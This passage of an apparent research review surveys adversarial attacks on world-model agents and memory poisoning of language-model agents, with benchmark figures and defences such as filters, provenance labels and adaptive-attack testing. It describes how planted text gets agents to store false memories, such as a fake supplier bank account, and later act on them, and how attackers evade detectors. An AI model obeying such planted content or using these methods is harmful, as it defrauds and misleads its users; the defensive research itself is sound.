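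The attack worked less well on models other than the one it was designed for. Perturbations computed on Matrix-Game reduced Astra's image quality from 0.553 to 0.515 in a smaller test, while those computed on Astra had almost no effect on Matrix-Game. Shen and colleagues suspect that resizing the images between the two models destroyed much of the perturbation.

BadWorld measured the quality of the generated videos, not harm to an agent that relied on them. The context image it attacks influences the whole video, but an altered frame in Visual Foresight leaves the buffer after a few steps, so an attacker would have to keep altering new ones. The garbled forecasts would probably also set off alarms.

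### Steering a forecast towards something false

Making a model predict a particular false event is harder. Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* with Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a model that generates robot videos from a picture and a written instruction. Developers can train robots on such videos. The attack made faint changes to the picture so that the model would follow a dangerous instruction instead of the user's safe one, for example by generating a video of the robot putting a knife on a plate bound for the microwave.

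The attack's success depended heavily on how familiar the scene was. With a camera position from the training data and a specific instruction, the attack never succeeded for six of the nine dangerous objects, and its highest success rate was 25%. With a slightly different camera position and a vague instruction, success rates ranged from 5% to 100%. Each figure comes from only 20 videos, but the pattern suggests that a model is easier to steer when it is uncertain. Many failed attacks still ruined the forecast, which supports the view that breaking a forecast is easier than controlling it.

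Rathbun and colleagues also made forecasts depend on the agent's next action by altering starting images so that the world model's predictions collapsed unless the agent chose the attacker's preferred action. When they corrupted 5% of the starting states used to train an agent inside a world model, the agent learned to take that action whenever a trigger object appeared and performed normally otherwise. This attack happens during training, but it shows that a perturbation's effect can depend on which action the agent takes.

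Attackers can also influence a forecast through inputs other than camera images. Some driving models generate future street scenes from a detailed road map and from three-dimensional boxes that mark the position, size and direction of each vehicle. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When World Models Dream Wrong*, attacked these inputs with a method called PhysCond-WMA. It first makes small changes while keeping the video close to normal, then gradually pushes the video towards a target image. The attack could, for example, turn a green traffic light red or a bus into a truck.

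On the stronger of two driving models, human raters judged 55% of the targeted attacks successful, while GPT-5 judged 30% successful. The human-rated success rate was 40% when only the map was altered and 39% when only the boxes were. A standard measure of video quality, where lower is better, barely changed, from 74.9 to 75.7.

These success rates are hard to interpret. Raters scored how badly each video had gone wrong, so an attack that nobody noticed would count as a failure. Guo and colleagues also report no ratings for unattacked videos, some of which might have scored badly too. As described, their method changes the model's noise estimate at each generation step, so the attacker may need access to the generation process as well as to the map and boxes. That would make the attack much less practical.

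The effect on driving was small. The average error in the planned path rose from 0.29 to 0.33 metres, and the collision rate from 0.15% to 0.19%. The planner in this test did not have to react to the consequences of its own decisions, so the test did not measure whether errors would accumulate on the road.

Altering the map would not by itself fool a detector like Visual Foresight. The forecast would be false but the camera image would still be genuine, and the detector would flag a large enough disagreement between them. The danger is greater in planning, where the car must choose between predicted futures before it can observe any of them.

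### Attacks on agents with world models

*WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which shares many authors with PhysCond-WMA, automates the search for damaging attacks on agents with a built-in world model. It chooses between up to five attack algorithms and adjusts settings such as the perturbation budget. The search starts with settings that worked on agents with similar internal behaviour, tests them in full episodes, and then uses a small language model to suggest improvements.

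The WMAttack paper reports attacks on DreamerV3, a widely used world-model agent, in 26 Atari games and 20 simulated control tasks. It compares WMAttack with random search and with a method adapted from Claudini, a system that searches for attacks on language models. It measures harm as a normalised drop, which is the loss in return divided by one plus the size of the normal return. An agent whose return falls from 99 to 0 has a normalised drop of 0.99, while a Pong agent whose return falls from 20 to −21 has a drop of about 1.95.

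| Tasks | Random search | Adapted Claudini | WMAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Atari games | 0.446 | 0.497 | 1.034 |
| The same games without Private Eye | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| 20 control tasks | 0.352 | 0.319 | 0.682 |

All three columns show agents under attack, so the rise from 0.497 to 1.034 measures the benefit of a better search, not the total harm. The Atari average also depends heavily on Private Eye, where the drop was 7.1, but without that game WMAttack still did nearly twice as much damage as either alternative. Some of its advantage may come from a longer search. It took 106 minutes on Atari, compared with 77 for the adapted Claudini method, and more than twice as long on the control tasks.

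No method changed the agent's score in Freeway or in one pendulum task, even though WMAttack changed about half of the agent's actions. The agents probably scored zero in these tasks before any attack, so the results aren't evidence of robustness.

The results show that testing an agent with weak attacks can make it look much safer than it is. They don't show that the prediction model caused the vulnerability, because WMAttack altered only the images, which affect every part of the agent, and most of the best attacks it found appear to target the policy's output. These attacks were also fairly visible. In Atari, the best ones allowed changes of 8 to 26 grey levels out of 255, compared with less than one in the Visual Foresight experiments.

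*ARB4WM* comes closer to separating the parts by using different attack objectives for the policy, the estimate of future reward, the latent code and the consistency of the model's dynamics. Across four agents related to DreamerV3 and 20 tasks, attacks on the other parts could do as much harm as attacks on the policy, and early or frequent perturbations were especially damaging. But an attack designed to disrupt the dynamics still has to pass through the image encoder, so it may also affect the policy directly. Researchers could isolate the prediction model by giving it the altered images while the rest of the agent received the true ones.

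An attacker may need to corrupt only a few forecasts, because an agent that plans by predicting many possible futures acts only on the one with the best score. *TRAP* (2026) describes an attack in which a hidden trigger lowers the scores of the few best futures so that the agent chooses a worse one. If an agent predicted 500 futures and the attacker affected only the best five, 99% of the forecasts would be unchanged. A detector that averaged forecasting errors over all 500 would probably miss the attack.

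### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to clean the images before the prediction model receives them. In a test on ten images, JPEG compression cut BadWorld's geometric error from 0.266 to 0.164, close to the normal 0.151. A smoothing method reduced it to 0.191. But the attack was not designed to withstand either defence. *ARB4WM* tested compression, smoothing and added noise against attackers who took them into account, and found that these defences restored little of the agents' performance. Stronger cleaning might help, but it could also remove details that matter, such as a ball only a few pixels wide.

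Defenders can instead check the forecast after the model has made it. Rathbun and colleagues tested the safety filter supplied with Cosmos and a second model that compares the video with the instruction. Without modification, these checks were unreliable or completely ineffective. *SteerTrace* mentions another approach, using a denoising network to detect corrupted forecasts. This may catch visible damage, but it would have little to detect in an attack like BadWAM's, which is designed to keep the forecast normal.

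To make the prediction model more resistant to attacks, Rathbun and colleagues recommend training both the image encoder and the predictor on adversarial examples, but they expect a trade-off between robustness and the model's ability to represent detail. This trade-off is particularly important for detection because a predictor that is insensitive to small changes in its input may also miss small, real movements. Visual Foresight detected fewer attacks when its forecasts were less accurate.

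Lin and colleagues suggested training the policy and the prediction model together, so that the policy would learn to handle forecast errors. This might make the agent more reliable when it has to act on a forecast. It could also make the two networks sensitive to the same patterns, which would help an attacker who needs to mislead the policy on both the observed and the predicted frame.

Average forecasting error is a poor measure of any defence's success, because one false forecast at the wrong moment can be enough for an attack to succeed. In *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how often a safety check predicts that a dangerous action is safe. For Visual Foresight, the nearest equivalent is the share of harmful actions that raise no alarm. Lin and colleagues' recall scores come close to measuring this, but only for attackers who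 ignored the prediction model.

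## What if the attacker can get false records written into memory?

A false frame soon drops out of a Pong agent's buffer, but an agent built on a language model may keep a false record for months. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent's memory store, because the agent itself saves the planted text.

Yang and colleagues, who built the MemoryDojo benchmark, describe persistent memory with two rules. The agent works in sessions of one task each. In session $t$ the user makes a request $x_t$, and $\tau_t$ is the full record of the session, including the agent's actions, everything it observed and its final answer. After the session, an update rule $U$ writes to the store $M$. Before each session, a retrieval rule $\rho$ picks out the entries that seem relevant to the new request:

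$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The model then reads the retrieved text $c_t$ and the request. The attacker acts only once, by appending text $p$ to one observation $o$, so the agent reads $o$ followed by $p$.

Suppose an agent reads a document in session 3 that falsely lists a new bank account for a supplier. The agent finishes its task correctly, and $U$ saves the new account to memory. In session 20 the user asks the agent to pay the supplier, $\rho$ retrieves the entry, and the agent sends the money to the attacker. By then the attacker may have deleted the document.

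One false observation can be enough, even though the attacker can't rewrite what the agent has already stored. If the agent acts on the false entry, the record of that session contains the harmful action, and $U$ may save that too, adding another harmful entry to memory.

### Four ways into the store

Dash and colleagues identify four ways that agents write to memory. An agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something, even if the instruction comes from a web page. It may have a standing policy of saving whatever seems relevant, so an attacker can get a plausible false fact saved without giving any instruction. When a conversation gets too long, the agent may summarize it, and a claim repeated several times looks important enough to keep. Some agents also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, which can include a harmful step that the attacker introduced. Each later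 run that ends without an error then seems to confirm the procedure.

Their benchmark, MPBench, contains 3,240 attacks through these channels. They ran it on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using GPT-OSS-120B. After each attack, they checked the agent's memory for the attacker's message, then made a related request in a new session to see whether the message affected the agent. Multiplying the success rates of the two stages gives the share of attacks that passed both.

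| Attack | OpenClaw: written | Used once written | Both | HERMES: written | Used once written | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | 18% | 44% | 8% | 43% | 86% | 37% |
| Instruction that waits for the user to agree to something | 68% | 14% | 9% | 76% | 93% | 71% |
| Repetition before a summary | 45% | 11% | 5% | 85% | 70% | 60% |
| Plausible false fact | 8% | 6% | 0.5% | 65% | 42% | 27% |
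| Invented record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 4% | 73% | 35% | 26% |
| Harmful step in a procedure | – | – | – | 58% | 62% | 36% |

The model was the same in both agents, so the large gap comes from how they handle memory. HERMES saves more freely and loads its stored memory into the model's context at the start of every session. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Saving and recalling freely helps an agent with long projects, so its designers can't remove this weakness without losing some of that benefit. The exact rates may not carry over to real use, because for email, Slack and web tasks the researchers gave the agent the poisoned text, labeled as untrusted, instead of letting the agent fetch it.

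### From a stored record to a harmful action

A false memory does no harm until the agent retrieves it and acts on it. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured writing, retrieval and action separately. Their attacker controls a document that the user shares with an assistant, but can't see the stored memories and takes no part in later sessions. The attacker uses one reusable template that can carry many different false memories about the user. To find the template, one language model proposed versions, a second explained why the unsuccessful ones had failed, and the first tried again.

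The researchers tested 700 combinations of document and false memory. Of these, 500 were meant to change what the assistant said, for example by inventing a preference for a brand, and 200 were meant to change what it did, such as where it uploaded files. The last two columns of the table cover the action memories when the user's later request was on a related subject.

| Model | Conversation memories written | Action memories written | Retrieved | Used once retrieved |
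|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

When the later request was unrelated to the false memory, the assistant retrieved an action memory only 13–18% of the time, and used 6–17% of those it retrieved. Over all three stages, attacks with related requests succeeded in 41–74% of cases for conversation and 3–66% for actions, depending on the model. Attacks with unrelated requests succeeded in at most 5%. The 99.8% figure for GPT-5.5 therefore overstates the danger of a randomly chosen false memory. But an attacker can choose a subject that the user is sure to raise, such as payments for someone in accounts.

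Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attack mainly because it tended not to save action memories. Once such a memory was stored, the model used it in 60% of related cases. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer false memories when the researchers changed its surrounding software, giving it the document format and memory tools of a Claude or Gemini assistant.

### How long one record can matter

MemoryDojo follows a single poisoned observation through up to 60 sessions. Yang and colleagues built 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and ran them with five memory systems. To adapt the attack to each system, a language model received a description of how that system stores and retrieves text, tested poisoned messages in a separate practice environment, and revised them based on where they failed. The table shows results for GPT-5.6-Luna when all tasks were of one kind, first with a plain message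 and then with an optimised one.

| Memory system | Message written | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks with the harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 99% → 98% | 90% → 93% | 21% → 44% |
| Graphiti (graph of facts) | 98% → 100% | 33% → 31% | 8% → 9% |
| Letta (core memory plus searchable archive) | 99% → 96% | 65% → 72% | 15% → 46% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 61% → 77% | 57% → 72% | 8% → 21% |
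| Memora (facts linked to full episodes) | 98% → 99% | 86% → 93% | 20% → 30% |

Graphiti almost always stored the message but usually failed to return it. It keeps the whole session but responds to searches with short extracted facts, and in one banking run the researchers inspected, those facts did not include the poisoned text. Optimising the message helped most against Letta, which already retrieved it often, because the improved wording made the agent more likely to obey it.

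The agent can also copy poisoned text into new memory entries. Among the Letta sessions that retrieved poisoned text, the share that included at least one later copy rose from 23% to 54% with the optimised message. Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries that agree with each other may make an instruction look like an established requirement. A consistent series of false frames causes the same problem for a prediction model, except that here the agent writes the supporting evidence itself.

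In longer runs that mixed the four kinds of task, the harm usually faded as the agent stored more. The exception was Letta, which keeps a core block of text permanently in view. It still took the harmful action in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions after the attack. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, Letta retrieved the message in only 8% of later tasks and never acted on it. Under the same conditions, Memora took the harmful action in 5% of later tasks, but did so at least once in 45% of the runs. So a full memory weakens the attack, but even a rare failure is serious if the harmful action is a bank transfer.

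### Were the earlier attacks realistic?

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) argue that much of the earlier work made attacks too easy. AgentPoison assumed direct access to the memory store, and MINJA assumed that the attacker could talk to the victim's agent. *Zombie Agents*, an attack through web pages, needed the agent to save the same message hundreds of times, which would fail against any memory that removes duplicates. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) similarly argues that MINJA's reported success rates of over 70% came largely from idealised settings.

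Torres and colleagues' own attack, GhostWriter, needs only one email or calendar invitation. They tested 16 scenarios on five memory systems and four models, after filling each memory with a simulated week of work. The agents saved about 98% of the messages, and about 60% of the attacks later changed what the agent did. ExpeL, which treats memories as examples of past attempts rather than as facts, was the least affected, at 28–63%. The attack evidently doesn't require repetition, although a week of email is a small memory compared with the histories in MemoryDojo.

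Another unrealistic assumption was that agents store text word for word. Many memory systems extract a few facts and rewrite them. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this processing badly weakens older attacks that rely on a *trigger*, an unusual phrase meant to bring back the false memory when the phrase appears in a later request. The extraction step may discard the trigger as noise, store it apart from the false claim or reword it. The paper's attack avoids these problems by linking the trigger and the claim in one natural statement, making the trigger resemble a name, and choosing a trigger that makes texts containing it look alike to the retrieval system. The table shows how often each attack determined a personal assistant's answer.

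| Attack | Text stored unchanged | A-Mem | LangMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 72% | 31% | 2% | 2% |
| MINJA | 45% | 26% | 3% | 3% |
| MemPoison | 99% | 89% | 83% | 95% |

Each memory held 2,000 ordinary entries, and MemPoison added one. After 40 more rounds of conversation, during which the system merged, updated or deleted entries, the attack still worked at least 90% of the time. Selective memory stopped attacks designed for a simpler store, but much of that protection disappeared once the attacker accounted for the selection.

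These rates count only requests that contain the trigger, so the attacker must also get the trigger into a later request, for instance through a document the user asks the agent to summarise. The success rate also depends on which model writes the memories. When Claude Opus 4.6 only answered questions and separate software managed the memory, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. In the HERMES agent, where the same model also decided what to save, the attack succeeded 12% of the time. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but this result and the Sonnet figures in *Hidden in Memory* both suggest that these models are better at refusing to save a suspicious memory than at ignoring one already stored.

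### Screening the text

The obvious defence is to inspect text before saving it. Existing filters look for *prompt injection*, meaning instructions hidden in content that the agent reads. Dash and colleagues tested four of these filters. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of poisoned inputs and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. It caught 84% of attacks with obvious signs such as commands, but only 43% of those that read like ordinary information. Adapting it to memory poisoning didn't help. When Torres and colleagues ran PromptArmor on their emails, it detected 85% of those that gave orders but 6% of those that made polite requests or described false facts.

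Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, used only plain false statements, such as a remark that the user has 15 playlists when the true number is 20. The attack added 360 of them, 1.2% of the memory, and the accuracy of the agent's answers fell from 85% to 30%. A filter that catches 83% of indirect prompt injections rejected none of the 360. The wording of such a statement doesn't reveal that it is false, so a filter would already need to know the true answer. The attack was more targeted than the 1.2% suggests, because each of the 120 test questions had three false statements written for it, but the attacker did not try to optimise them.

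A defence can also judge the source and likely effect of a memory. AM-Sentry, which Torres and colleagues propose, asks a language model to score each candidate. In the middle of its three levels of strictness, the agent saves a memory if

$$0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4 \quad \text{and} \quad t(1-o) < 0.6$$

Here $u$ is usefulness, $r$ is reliability, $t$ is how closely the memory resembles an instruction and $o$ is how well identified and trusted its source is. All four run from 0 to 1. A plain fact has $t = 0$, so the second condition cannot reject it, whatever its source. If the fact also seems essential, $u = 1$ and it passes the first condition even when $r = 0$. This fits the result that this level still admitted at least 70% of the poisoned memories with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

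The strictest level uses a seven-item checklist and a second model that looks for signs that the text manipulated the first. On three models, it reduced the share of attacks saved to an average of 15%, but on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, 77% were still saved. When a further check screened memories at retrieval, total attack success averaged below 12% on the three larger models and 20% on Llama. With the A-Mem system, answers matched the reference only slightly less closely, with the score falling by at most about 0.04. All of these attackers were static, and Torres and colleagues say that an adaptive one might get around both the checklist and the screen.

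Other filters reduce the agent's accuracy more. Wang and colleagues discarded candidate memories that a language model found improbable. The strictest setting cut MemPoison's success to 40%, but the agent then answered 71% of ordinary questions correctly, compared with 86% at the loosest setting. Yang and colleagues also cite experiments in which filters that screened entries one at a time admitted records that became harmful only when the agent retrieved several together.

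### When the attacker knows the screen

Pulipaka and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker. They strengthened the assistant's instructions against saving memories from documents, then repeated their search for a template with those instructions in place. The table shows the share of false conversation memories written under the most carefully optimised instructions.

| Model | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
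|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 6.2% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.4% | 25.2% |

Testing only the original attack would have made all six models look nearly safe. The instructions did little harm to normal use, since the assistants still saved memories when users directly asked them to.

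The zeros for Claude and Gemini are encouraging but don't prove that no attack would work. With some of the simpler defences, the adaptive template did worse than the original (6.6% compared with 21.0% on Claude with basic instructions, for example). An attacker who knows the defence can still use the original template, so the search must have missed better options.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) reports that a defence called SENTINEL failed more completely. SENTINEL checks the wording of memories for signs that the agent's own reasoning has been forged. Such forgeries may falsely record that the agent has already carried out a safety step. When a language model was given the list of signs and reworded the forgeries, the attack's success returned to its undefended level on every model tested, and capable models succeeded at the first attempt.

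The paper's alternative is to check the claim, regardless of its wording, against a separate log of actions the agent executed. New entries can only be added at the end of the log, and a chain of cryptographic codes makes later tampering detectable. The check takes about 0.12% as long as one call to the language model. The log is a stronger version of Visual Foresight's record of actions. The check can't verify claims about the outside world, such as a supplier's account number, because the log contains only the agent's actions.

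### Recording where a memory came from

A *provenance* label records the source of each memory, so that the agent can treat text from a stranger's email differently from a statement by the user. The label has to stay attached when the agent rewrites the memory. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a summary can make outside content look like the user's own history. The paper's defence therefore relies on labels that the platform maintains, not on the text itself.

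One way to use the labels is to rank trusted memories higher. Karunanidhi tested this in Aegis, a memory product that Karunanidhi's company develops. The ranking adds a similarity score with weight $w_s$ to a trust score with weight $w_t$, along with some smaller terms. User statements score 0.7 for trust and untrusted text scores 0. An untrusted memory comes out ahead if its advantage in similarity exceeds

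$$\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}$$

With the product's default weights of 0.15 and 0.60, this margin is 0.175. The false statements echoed the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32. This exceeded the margin, so the defence had no measurable effect. Changing the weights to 0.35 and 0.45 raised the margin to 0.544 and accuracy under attack from 30% to 48%. But when there was no attack and the true answers came through an untrusted channel, the same weights pushed all of them out of the results, and accuracy fell from 86% to 4%.

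Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work well and suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text may be untrusted, but did not build such a system. Karunanidhi tested only two settings, so a value between them might do better against this attack. An attacker could then try to overcome the new margin by optimising the wording.

Another approach lets the agent read untrusted memories but restricts what it may do with them. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) compared no defence, labels visible to the model, and labels enforced by the surrounding software. Under enforcement, an untrusted memory can't start an action such as a payment until the user confirms it. Each of six models worked through 60 simulated office sessions with 150 planted false memories. The last two columns cover runs without an attacker and show the share of requests the agent completed correctly without involving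 the user.

| Model | Attacks succeeding, no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Completed unaided, no defence | Completed unaided, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 86% |
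| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 86% |

All six models reach 86% because Motwani's workload included 15 genuine facts from outside documents and 105 requests with a known answer. Each outside fact required one exchange with the user, and 15 out of 105 is 14%, which leaves 86%. After the exchange, the agent stored the fact as the user's own statement, so the number of exchanges grows with the number of outside facts the agent relies on, not with how often it uses them.

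The careful models needed more help from the user when the system showed labels without enforcing them. Gemini completed only 70% of requests unaided. When the system tidied its memory, it merged the user's answers with untrusted notes on the same subject and marked the result as untrusted, so the model asked the user the same question again. The version that enforced labels kept the user's answers separate from the untrusted notes.

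Provenance labels also help after an attack. When Motwani withdrew the poisoned documents at the end of each run, the labelled memories lost every planted item. Without labels, 67% to 93% of the saved items remained, because the agent's notes didn't record their source. Motwani did not measure how many genuine memories were also lost.

These attacks used fixed, simple wording. Rewording them would not by itself defeat the enforced rules, which ignore how a memory is phrased. An adaptive attacker would more likely try to give a memory a false origin or win the user's approval. In tests reported in *Forget to Improve* (2026), taking a memory's origin into account cut the success of planted memories from about 80% to zero, but an attacker who could make an entry look like the agent's own work recovered part of that success.

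Motwani's simulated user approved one in ten bad confirmation requests, and those approvals account for all of the successful attacks on Llama in the enforced condition. When the user approved half of the bad requests, the success rate on Llama rose to 15%. It stayed at zero for both Claude models and Gemini because they never proposed using an untrusted memory for an action, so the user had no bad requests to approve.

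## Which adaptive attackers have not been tested?

A defence may survive an adaptive attack because the defence is strong or because the attack was badly built. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, broke all ten detectors of tampered images that they examined. For each detector, they chose a loss function (the quantity an attack optimises) to suit its design. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) summarises their advice to researchers, which includes using strong attacks, testing on several datasets and reporting false alarms as well as detections. It also notes that a stronger attack later broke feature squeezing, one of the detectors that Lin, Liu and colleagues compared with Visual Foresight.

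By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive test, up from almost none in 2017. But Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all 13 recent defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Many of the original tests had reused an attack that beat an older defence, without adapting it to the new one.

### What a fair test requires

One of those 13 defences resembles Visual Foresight. It protects a speech recogniser by transcribing the first part of a recording separately and comparing the result with the beginning of the full transcript. The two usually differ if the recording has been tampered with.

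The defence's designers had tried three adaptive attacks, and one of them looked almost right to Tramèr and colleagues. What made them suspicious was that it sometimes failed even with no limit on how much it could change the recording. An unlimited attacker should always succeed eventually, if only by drowning out the original sound, so something was probably wrong with the attack. Their own version minimised

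$$L\big(f(x'), t\big) + L\big(f(x'_{\text{pre}}), t_{\text{pre}}\big)$$

Here $f(x')$ is the transcript of the altered recording, $t$ is the phrase the attacker wants, and "pre" marks the first part of each. Both terms target a fixed phrase. If the second term targeted the current full transcript instead, the two terms would conflict during the search.

This attack produced the chosen phrase and fooled the detector every time. The median change it needed was 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 without the detector, an increase of about 12%. That increase is a useful measure of a defence, and nobody appears to have published it for Visual Foresight.

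Tramèr and colleagues also see it as a warning sign when an adaptive attack does no better than one that ignores the defence. This happened with some of the defences that Pulipaka and colleagues tested. Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying quite different search methods, because variants of the same gradient attack tend to fail together.

Language model researchers have had to relearn much of this. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. On a selected subset of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while participants in a human competition collectively succeeded in all of them. A defence that has survived only one automated attack may therefore still be easy for a person to beat.

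The number of attempts an attacker gets also matters. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker knows a defence's prompts and decision rules, but not its weights, and can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds. This limit keeps the test affordable, but one standard attack on language models uses about 256,000 queries to optimise a single short piece of text. Withstanding ten rounds is therefore much weaker evidence of robustness than withstanding a long search.

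*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing defences that control an agent's actions from outside the model. Its attacker knows the policy that the monitor enforces, forges the origin of text where possible, and tries to persuade the user to approve a bad action. These attacks are the most likely to work against the enforced source labels that Motwani tested. The protocol also includes a count of how often the agent asks for approval, because a user who gets too many requests may stop reading them.

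Building a separate attack for each defence used to take an expert's time. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), the best AI agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises but only 9 of 51 taken from real research code. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so testing a defence properly probably takes less expert time now.

Researchers testing a sequential agent should also say when the attack starts and whether the attacker can alter an observation again after the agent has stored it. They should measure harm and alarms in the same episodes, because otherwise the attacks that escape detection may not be the ones that do damage.

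### Two tests from video

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*, built a detector for tampered video frames that works much like Visual Foresight but does not use a record of actions. It uses *optical flow*, an estimate of how each pixel moves between two frames, to shift the pixels of an earlier frame to where they should be now, producing a "pseudo frame". The detector runs the same vision network on the pseudo frame and the real one and treats a large difference between the two outputs as a sign of tampering.

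AdvIT caught more than 95% of tampered frames, and the rate stayed almost the same against an adaptive attacker. The paper's supplement gives that attacker's objective, which is essentially to minimise

$$\ell\big(g(x_t+\delta),\,y\big)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ell\big(g(\hat{x}_i),\,y\big)$$

where $g$ is the vision network, $y$ is the false output the attacker wants, and $\hat{x}_i$ is the pseudo frame made from the $i$-th earlier frame. The attacker knows the detector and the flow estimator, and allows for random noise that the defender adds to the flow. This looks like a thorough test, but the only thing the attacker can change is $\delta$, the perturbation to the current frame.

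That restriction favours the defence because every pixel in a pseudo frame comes from an earlier frame that the attacker has left clean. The attacker can move those pixels to the wrong places by distorting the flow estimate, but can't add a harmful pattern to them. An attacker who altered each frame as it arrived could add harmful patterns to the earlier frames too.

The supplement includes tests with tampered earlier frames, and detection remained close to perfect. The attacks in those tests perturbed each frame independently and didn't account for the detector, and their perturbations presumably stopped working once the flow had shifted them. So AdvIT has been tested against an attacker who knew the detector and one who altered several frames, but the supplement doesn't describe an attacker who did both.

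More history helped AdvIT detect independent attacks. For attacks that changed frames used for object detection by up to 32 grey levels, its AUC (the chance that it scores a tampered frame as more suspicious than a clean one) rose from 83.5% with one earlier frame to about 95% with five.

Lo and Patel (2020) point out in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* that AdvIT only raises an alarm and does not repair the frame. They describe a similar defence that repairs frames using clean neighbours, but its designers had reported only black-box tests. This defence would have no clean neighbours to use if the attacker altered every frame.

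*Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2023) directly compared informed and uninformed attackers, who placed a patch in the scene to attack networks that estimate optical flow. The two defences, LGS and ILP, detect areas where brightness changes sharply, as it does in most adversarial patches, and darken or paint over them. Neither defence checks consistency over time, so the results are evidence about adaptive testing rather than about memory. The table shows how far, in pixels, the patch changed the motion that one network, FlowNetC, estimated elsewhere in the image.

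| Defence | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | – |
| LGS | 3.8 | 23.4 |
| ILP | 4.7 | 55.3 |

In a static test, the defences would have looked very effective and almost equal. The informed attacker undid most of ILP's benefit just by penalising sharp changes within the patch.

On the six other networks, both defences made the estimates less stable even against the uninformed attacker. The estimates of RAFT, one of the best networks, changed by 0.33 pixels without a defence and by 1.45 with LGS. Scheurer and colleagues suspected that the defence was responsible, so they drew a checkerboard patch by hand to trigger the filter. The patch changed RAFT's estimates by only 0.19 pixels without the defence, but by 1.45 with it.

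Those figures measure how much the estimate changes, not whether it gets worse. LGS normally damages small areas all over an image, so a patch that draws the filter to one place can improve the estimate elsewhere. A test on an agent avoids this problem if it reports the agent's return.

### What attackers could know and change

The table covers the main defences against false observations and false memories. "Tested" means researchers tried the defence against an attacker with the power named in the column, whether or not the defence worked. "Partly" means the test was weak or covered only some of that power. "Not found" means there appears to be no published test, though one may exist. A dash means the column doesn't apply. "Changed memory" means altering stored records directly, not through new observations.

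| Defence | Knew policy | Knew detector | Knew prediction model | Changed one new observation | Changed all new observations | Changed memory | Longest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Foresight | Tested | Not found | Not found | Tested | Tested | Partly | Whole game |
| AD3 (action patterns) | Tested | Not found | – | Not found | Tested | Not found | Whole game |
| ATLA and GRAD (recurrent policies) | Tested | – | – | Not found | Tested | Not found | Whole episode |
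| DMBP (cleaning from past estimates) | Tested | – | Partly | Partly | Tested | Not found | Whole game |
| CUSUM detector facing illusory attacks | Tested | Tested | Partly | Not found | Tested | Not found | Whole episode |
| Surprise check in a world model | Partly | Not found | Not found | Tested | Tested | Partly | One clip |
| AdvIT | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Partly | Not found | A few frames |
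| Camera checked against joint sensors | Tested | Tested | – | Not found | Tested | – | Whole task |
| Instructions against saving false memories | Partly | Tested | – | Tested | Not found | Not found | One document |
| Enforced source labels | Not found | Not found | – | Tested | Partly | Not found | 60 sessions |

Two cells marked "tested" in the same row may come from different experiments, as they do for AdvIT, so the combinations are less well tested than they appear from the individual cells.

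### Fooling the policy, the predictor and the detector together

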